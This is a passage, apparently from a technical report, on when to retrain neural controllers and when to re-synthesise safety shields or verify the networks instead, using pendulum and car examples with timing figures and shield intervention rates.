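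A similar calculation applies to verifying each network instead of shielding it. For the pendulum with the strong motor, certified training and verification together take about 104 seconds per network. Ordinary training takes 2.59 seconds per network, and the shield needs a single VRL synthesis of 439 seconds. On these figures, shielding takes less total time for five or more networks. With the weak motor, certified training takes 11 minutes, so shielding takes less time even for a single network. These times come from different machines and slightly different tasks, so the comparison is only rough. The shield also adds some running time at every step, which a verified network avoids.

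None of this shows that rebuilding the shield is worthwhile. The original pendulum network triggered its shield 65 times in 50,000 seconds of simulated operation, or about once every 13 minutes. If a retrained network triggers the existing shield as rarely, replacing it would improve almost nothing.

### When to retrain and re-shield together

When the environment changes and the old proof fails a recheck, the machine needs a new proof before it can run safely again. Whether the network also needs retraining depends on the change, as the experiments of Zhu and colleagues show. With the longer pole, the new shield almost never intervened, so retraining could hardly have made the system safer or smoother. With the heavier pendulum, the shield intervened about once every six seconds on average. With the added obstacle, it intervened about twice a second, which means the car's network was badly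 out of date.

For the car, it makes sense to both retrain the network and synthesise a new shield. The new shield took 392 seconds. If retraining took 1,500 seconds, as the larger networks' initial training did, the two together would take about half an hour. For the pendulum, the decision should depend on whether it still does its job well enough.

It is usually better to make the new shield before retraining the network. VRL can fit the shield to the old network under the new equations, so the machine can return to work after a few minutes while the developers retrain the network in simulation. They can train the network with the new shield on and, if necessary, add a branch to the shield afterwards to fit the retrained network.

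Retraining the network before synthesising the new shield would give VRL a more suitable network to imitate, but the machine would be idle for longer, and any training on the physical machine would be unprotected. This order is preferable only if the old network is so unsuited to the new environment that VRL can't derive a safe program from it. A grid shield does not depend on the network, so it can be synthesised during retraining, and the wait is the longer of the two times instead of their sum. Developers who want to train under the new shield still have to wait for it.

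Shi and colleagues note that a shield is often the only practical remedy when training is prohibitively expensive or when an outside supplier keeps the network's weights secret. In these cases, T no longer matters. The engineer has to decide whether the old network is useful enough to keep behind a new shield, or whether to run the machine on the fallback controller alone until the supplier provides a better network.

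A team that expects frequent changes can also try to renew both the network and the proof less often. Zakka and colleagues randomly vary the simulated robot's dynamics during training, so that the network learns to handle a range of conditions. Feng and colleagues' parametric proofs also cover a range of conditions. If the two ranges matched, a new load or a worn part within them would require neither a new network nor a new proof. Nobody appears to have measured the cost of this combination, but it would add to M and T at the start and save both T and S at each later change.
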